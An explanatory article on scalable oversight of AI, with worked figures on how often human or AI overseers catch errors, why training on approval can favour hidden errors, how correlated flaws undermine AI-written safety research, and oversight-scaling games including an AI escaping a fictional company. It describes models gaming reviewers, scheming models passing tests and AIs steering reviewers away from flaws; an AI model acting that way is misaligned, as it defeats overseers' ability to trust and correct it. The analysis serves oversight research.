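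If expert judgement is weak on a large question, overseers could split it into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues question how far this can go. They accept that some fuzzy tasks (those with no crisp right answer) are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. The difficult ones are those on which people's judgement is also systematically wrong. Their example is the aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected the physicists, but if overseers mistakenly judge a dangerous AI to be safe, there might not be time to correct the mistake.

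Suppose researchers have to decide whether a new AI system is safe to release, and they split the decision into smaller questions. One might be how much they can infer about the new system from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could agree on every number in the experiment and still disagree about this. Splitting the question again might produce more disagreements of the same kind.

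Debate and similar methods assume that a person can judge each part correctly. If two AIs narrow a dispute to whether that experiment is relevant, the judge must still answer a question on which experts disagree. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both this critique and the original proposal for debate.

Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the parts may need to be much easier. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten separate judgements, all of which must be right. If people get each one right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they get all ten right only 35% of the time. To match someone who judges the whole question correctly 60% of the time, they would need to get each part right about 95% of the time. Shared mistakes would change these figures and make the answers harder to combine.

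Leike doesn't think automated research has to wait for a solution. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time, so automating the rest would help a great deal. Models could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas. Researchers would then keep the interesting findings and have the models replicate them many times. Replication can show that a result is real, but not whether it bears on the safety of a future system, which is the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

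They propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give AI agents the notes and code from a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether non-experts working with the agents reach the conclusions that later proved correct. In another test, one AI would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and people would look for them with help from a second AI. Because researchers would know the errors in advance, they could measure how often people catch them in research that takes judgement to evaluate.

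## How much error detection do alignment strategies need?

The hidden-error test that Bowkis and colleagues propose would produce a detection rate, but whether that rate is high enough depends on what people's judgements are used for. Catching 90% of errors may be enough for training a chatbot but far too little for overseeing a system that can do irreversible harm. Developers might use the judgements to train a model, to approve an AI's actions, or to decide whether to trust safety research that an AI produced.

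### Training on people's verdicts

In training, an escaped error earns a reward, so the model makes that error more often. Whether this outweighs the reward for correct work depends on how often overseers approve each. They approve correct work at a rate of 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate. If they catch one type of error at a rate *dᵢ*, they approve it at a rate of 1 − *dᵢ*. That type of error pays at least as well as correct work when

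1 − *dᵢ* ≥ 1 − *f*, or equivalently *dᵢ* ≤ *f*

Overseers therefore don't need to catch most errors, as long as they reject each type of error more often than they reject correct work. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people rejected 37.5% of the model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, so they met this condition on average. But they could do so and still almost never catch a particular type of error.

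Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 outputs are correct, 19 contain ordinary errors and one contains a hidden error, such as a missing premise. Overseers catch 95% of the ordinary errors and 5% of the hidden ones, and reject 10% of correct outputs. Their overall detection rate is 90.5%, but they approve hidden errors more often (95% of the time) than correct work (90%). The table is based on a very simple kind of training, in which each round makes every kind of output more common in proportion to how often overseers approve it.

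| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary errors | Hidden errors | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 55 | 80% | almost 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 81 | 50% | almost 0 | 50% | 5% |

At first, training works well because it removes ordinary errors. Hidden errors then slowly replace correct work. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise from 74% to 92.5% over 81 rounds, by which time half of the outputs would be wrong.

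Real training is more complicated, and a model may not be able to make the hidden error on every question. Developers may also stop long before round 55. But as long as overseers prefer the hidden error to correct work, more training of this kind makes the error more common.

Catching 15% of the hidden errors instead of 5% would help, because overseers would then approve them less often than correct work, but catching 99% of ordinary errors instead of 95% would not. Making overseers more suspicious in general doesn't help either. In the bell-curve model, when *dᵢ* ≤ *f*, overseers' sensitivity to that type of error is zero or negative, so lowering their threshold for flagging work raises both *dᵢ* and *f* without changing which is higher. Overseers need a way to recognise that particular error, and developers first have to find out that it exists.

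Overseers need to catch a larger share of hidden errors on hard tasks, where the model often can't produce correct work. Suppose an honest attempt is right half the time, and overseers reject 20% of correct answers and 80% of honest mistakes. They then approve 50% of honest attempts (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%), so they must catch more than 50% of hidden errors to approve them less often than honest attempts. If honest attempts were always right, the threshold would be 20%.

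Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have this effect on AI-written alignment research, leaving errors mostly where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They give an argument for this but no measured detection rates. They also worry about AI agents designing the measures of alignment that other research tries to improve. A flaw that reviewers missed in one of those measures would affect every later study that optimised for it.

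Developers could instead train models only on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to other tasks. For example, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. This avoids rewarding errors that people miss, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone still has to judge the new experiments to know whether the skill carried over. If the existing honesty tests are poor, the training may also teach the wrong thing.

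### Approving dangerous actions

An AI agent may ask a person for permission before it deletes files, sends money or changes its own access rights. If it makes *n* dangerous requests and the overseer catches each one independently with probability *d*, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *dⁿ*

With *d* at 99% and 100 dangerous requests, this is about 63%.

| Detection rate | 1 dangerous request | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
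|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If an agent makes 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the overseer faces 100 dangerous requests. To keep the chance that even one goes undetected at 1%, the overseer would need a 99.99% chance of catching each.

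People can reach very high detection rates by refusing almost everything. Evans and colleagues' radiologists had a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the laboratory. Someone with that sensitivity who caught 99% of dangerous requests would also reject about 70% of safe ones. Catching 99% with a false alarm rate of 1% requires a sensitivity of about 4.7. Even the rescaled estimates from groups of nine in Epping and colleagues' field experiment, which caught 91% of cancerous cells with 3% false alarms, had a sensitivity of only about 3.2.

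Dangerous requests may be easier to recognise than cancerous cells, since a command to delete a company's database is fairly obvious. Software can also block whole categories of action without human review. People then only have to judge the requests that no simple rule covers, although these are probably harder to judge.

The requirement also depends on what the organisation does after it catches something. The 63% figure applies when the overseer refuses a dangerous request and the agent carries on. If the organisation shuts the agent down at the first catch, the chance that any dangerous request gets through is only 1%, because the overseer would have to miss the first one. An overseer who catches 37% of dangerous requests would let through an average of 1.7 before the first catch. This is a large improvement if the organisation can undo the damage, but not if a single missed request is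 catastrophic.

Stopping at the first catch is wasteful when most objections are false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the 99,900 safe requests above would produce 999 false alarms, and the organisation would need a quick way to tell them from real attempts. If it began to treat objections as routine, it would lose the benefit of stopping at the first catch.

Some researchers are trying to control the risk across a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees for AI agents already in use. It combines techniques for making agents cautious with conformal methods, which set statistical limits on error. Such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling earlier ones, and an agent trying to get past its overseer could break that assumption.

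### Relying on safety research by AI

When AI systems do the safety research, people have to decide how much confidence a whole body of results deserves. Averaging many results removes errors that are unrelated, but it leaves the errors they share. If the errors in *N* studies of equal quality have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent studies:

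*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten studies are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of further studies can bring that above 3.3.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, written by one AI system, that each offer evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers all rely on the same mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do, all ten could be misleading.

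Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model produces a reassuring result 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time, and that the probability of scheming before any research is 50%. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower that probability to about one in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by all ten papers is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass each test as often as a safe one. The ten papers would then lower the probability of scheming only to about 9%. A hundred such papers would leave it at about 9%, because almost all of the remaining doubt is about the theory.

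In the same example, reviewers would have to catch about 90% of faulty shared theories to lower the probability of scheming from 9% to about 1%, even if they never rejected a sound one. The BMJ's reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in medical papers. At that rate, the probability would fall to about 7%.

Reviewers can't always see that results depend on each other. They can easily notice that two papers used the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. The dependence can also change suddenly. For instance, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and their results would all fail together once a model learned to do so.

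They suggest several ways to make the problem smaller. Safety engineers already draw networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. An AI could also write a few new papers summarising the findings of a large collection, and developers could score them by how well a second AI predicted the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have fewer papers to read, but the score would measure only how faithfully the new papers summarise the collection. A faithful summary would repeat any mistake the collection shares.

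### What repeated checks buy

If one check is too weak, an organisation can repeat it. Recchia and colleagues' participants caught about 37% of errors and wrongly flagged about 18% of correct outputs. If ten people like this checked each output independently, and one objection was enough to reject it, only about 1% of errors would escape (0.63¹⁰), but about 86% of correct outputs would also be rejected (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

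The table compares independent checks with checks that share a blind spot. In the second case, half of the errors are of a kind that nobody catches, and people catch 74% of the rest, which also gives an average of 37%.

| Number of checks | Errors caught, independent checks | Errors caught, shared blind spot | Correct work accepted, independent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 82% |
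| 2 | 60% | 47% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 14% |

The shared blind spot removes about four fifths of the gain from ten checks, and nearly all of what remains comes from the second and third checks. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a single detection rate. They have to give the same errors to several people and see whether those people miss the same ones.

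Zhang and colleagues worked out when repeated checks provide enough evidence to accept an AI's claim. Someone must first set an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes each check, and that limit must hold whatever the AI says and whatever happened earlier in the review. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by the limit after each passed check. One failed check ends the review. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For example, if a false claim passes each check at most half the time, five passes give a score of 32, above the 20 required for a *δ* of 5%.

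The limit must hold regardless of what happened earlier, and it doesn't when people share a blind spot. In the table, an error has a 63% chance of passing the first check. An error that passes is probably one that nobody can see, so its chance of passing the second check is 85%. Multiplying 63% by itself would therefore underestimate the chance that an error passes both checks.

An AI could also steer a reviewer's follow-up questions away from a flaw. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the reviewer decide in advance how often to ask a question picked at random from a complete list. These random questions provide some protection even if all the others catch nothing.

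Several small checks can be better than one large check if people do the small ones more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person could redo the whole multiplication or run five quick tests that use random numbers, each of which misses a wrong answer at most half the time. They allowed the same total effort for both methods and aimed to accept no more than 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

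| Method | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five quick tests met both targets. But no people took part, and the researchers assumed how hard each task would be. Redoing the multiplication also met both targets when they halved its assumed difficulty. Few judgements about alignment research can be checked by anything like these quick tests, which have a mathematically guaranteed rate of missed errors.

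Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much combining AI judges improves error detection. She copied correct records of AI agents working with simulated medical records and put one error in each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six AI models then judged the correct and faulty records separately. Her main measure was the share of faulty records a judge flagged minus the share of matching correct records it flagged. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same errors.

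The combined judges also caught some types of error more often than others. Given the agent's full record, a majority caught every wrong patient and every wrong dose, but only 35% of cases in which the agent misreported a value. Individual judges caught 49% of those cases on average, so voting made detection of these errors worse. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that a faulty record was safe, the judge's explanation noted that the reported value contradicted the medical record, but the judge approved the faulty record anyway. Asking the same judge again would have helped little, since repeated judgements agreed 93.4% of the time.

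Adding a different kind of checker helped much more. Ghafouri wrote a program that applied fixed rules, such as whether the agent had looked up a required test result before ordering a drug. The program caught 71% of the errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about what we would expect if their misses were unrelated (96%). For example, the majority caught all the wrong medical codes that the program missed, which was every one of them. So an organisation may gain more from adding one check that works differently than from adding five of the same kind.

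These judges were all AI models, and the errors were planted in short tasks. Human checks may overlap less or more than theirs did, but they probably do overlap. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, overseers' verdicts matched one another's more closely than they matched the truth.

### When the overseer is weaker than the AI

Developers want to know how these rates will change as the gap between overseer and AI grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by treating oversight as a game in which one player, the Houdini, tries to get past the other, the Guard. They gave every model one rating for each role, on the chess scale that Khan and colleagues used for debaters, so equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning. The Guard needs a rating about 800 points higher than the Houdini's to win 99% of the time, and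 about 1,600 points higher to win 99.99% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, rise with general ability, and level off once the model played about as well as anyone could. Language models played four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion.
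- In debate, a judge reads an argument between two AIs.
- In the code game, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it.
- In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, the attacker's rating rose faster with general ability than the Guard's did, because more capable attackers produced working code more often. They were no better at hiding malicious code, since Guards caught their working code about as often as they caught weaker models' working code.

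Engels and colleagues used these trends to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make the overseer more likely to win each game, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, that both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and that the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The chance of success is then 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three, so two steps are best.

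With the number of steps that worked best for each game, they estimated these chances of success against a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would win half of the debates, so even the debate figure is barely better than chance. The estimates are also extrapolations from experiments in which the 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a maximum gap of 274. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and said the hidden code was often obvious to people.

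Every overseer in the study was a language model. Nobody has placed people on these curves, so we don't know how many points separate a human expert from a given model, or how quickly the expert's success falls as that gap grows. A developer can replace a Guard with a more capable one, but people improve slowly unless they get better tools, and studies of critics and debate have found that these tools help only in some settings. In nested oversight, people might only have to oversee the first model, but the rest of the chain would depend on whether they judged it correctly.

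Engels and colleagues also describe how risk builds up if a developer repeats such a process. If each round has a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, and rounds happen at intervals of *τ*, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

*τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With a round every six months, this is about three years and four months at a 10% risk per round and about 34 years at a 1% risk. They contrast these risks with American standards for other technologies, such as a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour for aircraft. The formula assumes the same risk every time, but the risk may fall if developers learn from near misses or rise if each new model is harder to oversee.

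### Auditing whether people understand the work

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn that people may lose track of AI-written research well before it becomes too hard for experts, simply because there is so much of it. They cite an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite a randomised experiment in which using AI left developers with a weaker understanding of a programming library they were learning, without saving them much time.

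They propose testing people instead of outputs. Independent auditors embedded in a company would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They would then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice and question them, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those questioned could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to show that they understood it when they approved the work.

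The people would need to deeply understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They would also need a good grasp of the results. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that.

A team that failed would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until its members could show they understood the work. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the team's right to release anything and withdraw affected releases. The company could not punish individuals for a poor result, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

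Each additional audit gives auditors another chance to find a failure. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors recognised only half, they would need about 35 audits instead of 17.

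Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to find out whether human attention is already declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with evidence of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The share of changes that people reviewed at all stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use, but fell below 30% for accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes.

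This suggests reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss. Code that needs less correction would also get fewer comments, and open-source projects may differ from AI companies' internal work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore use such figures to choose what to audit, not as evidence that people have stopped understanding the work.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature and that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may be reluctant to fail it. Companies could start with a pilot that has no binding consequences. They could also plant known errors in some of the AI's work and compare how many each team catches with how well it does in the audit. If teams that pass catch no more errors than teams that fail, passing is little evidence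 that a team can oversee the AI, even if the team can explain the AI's work well.
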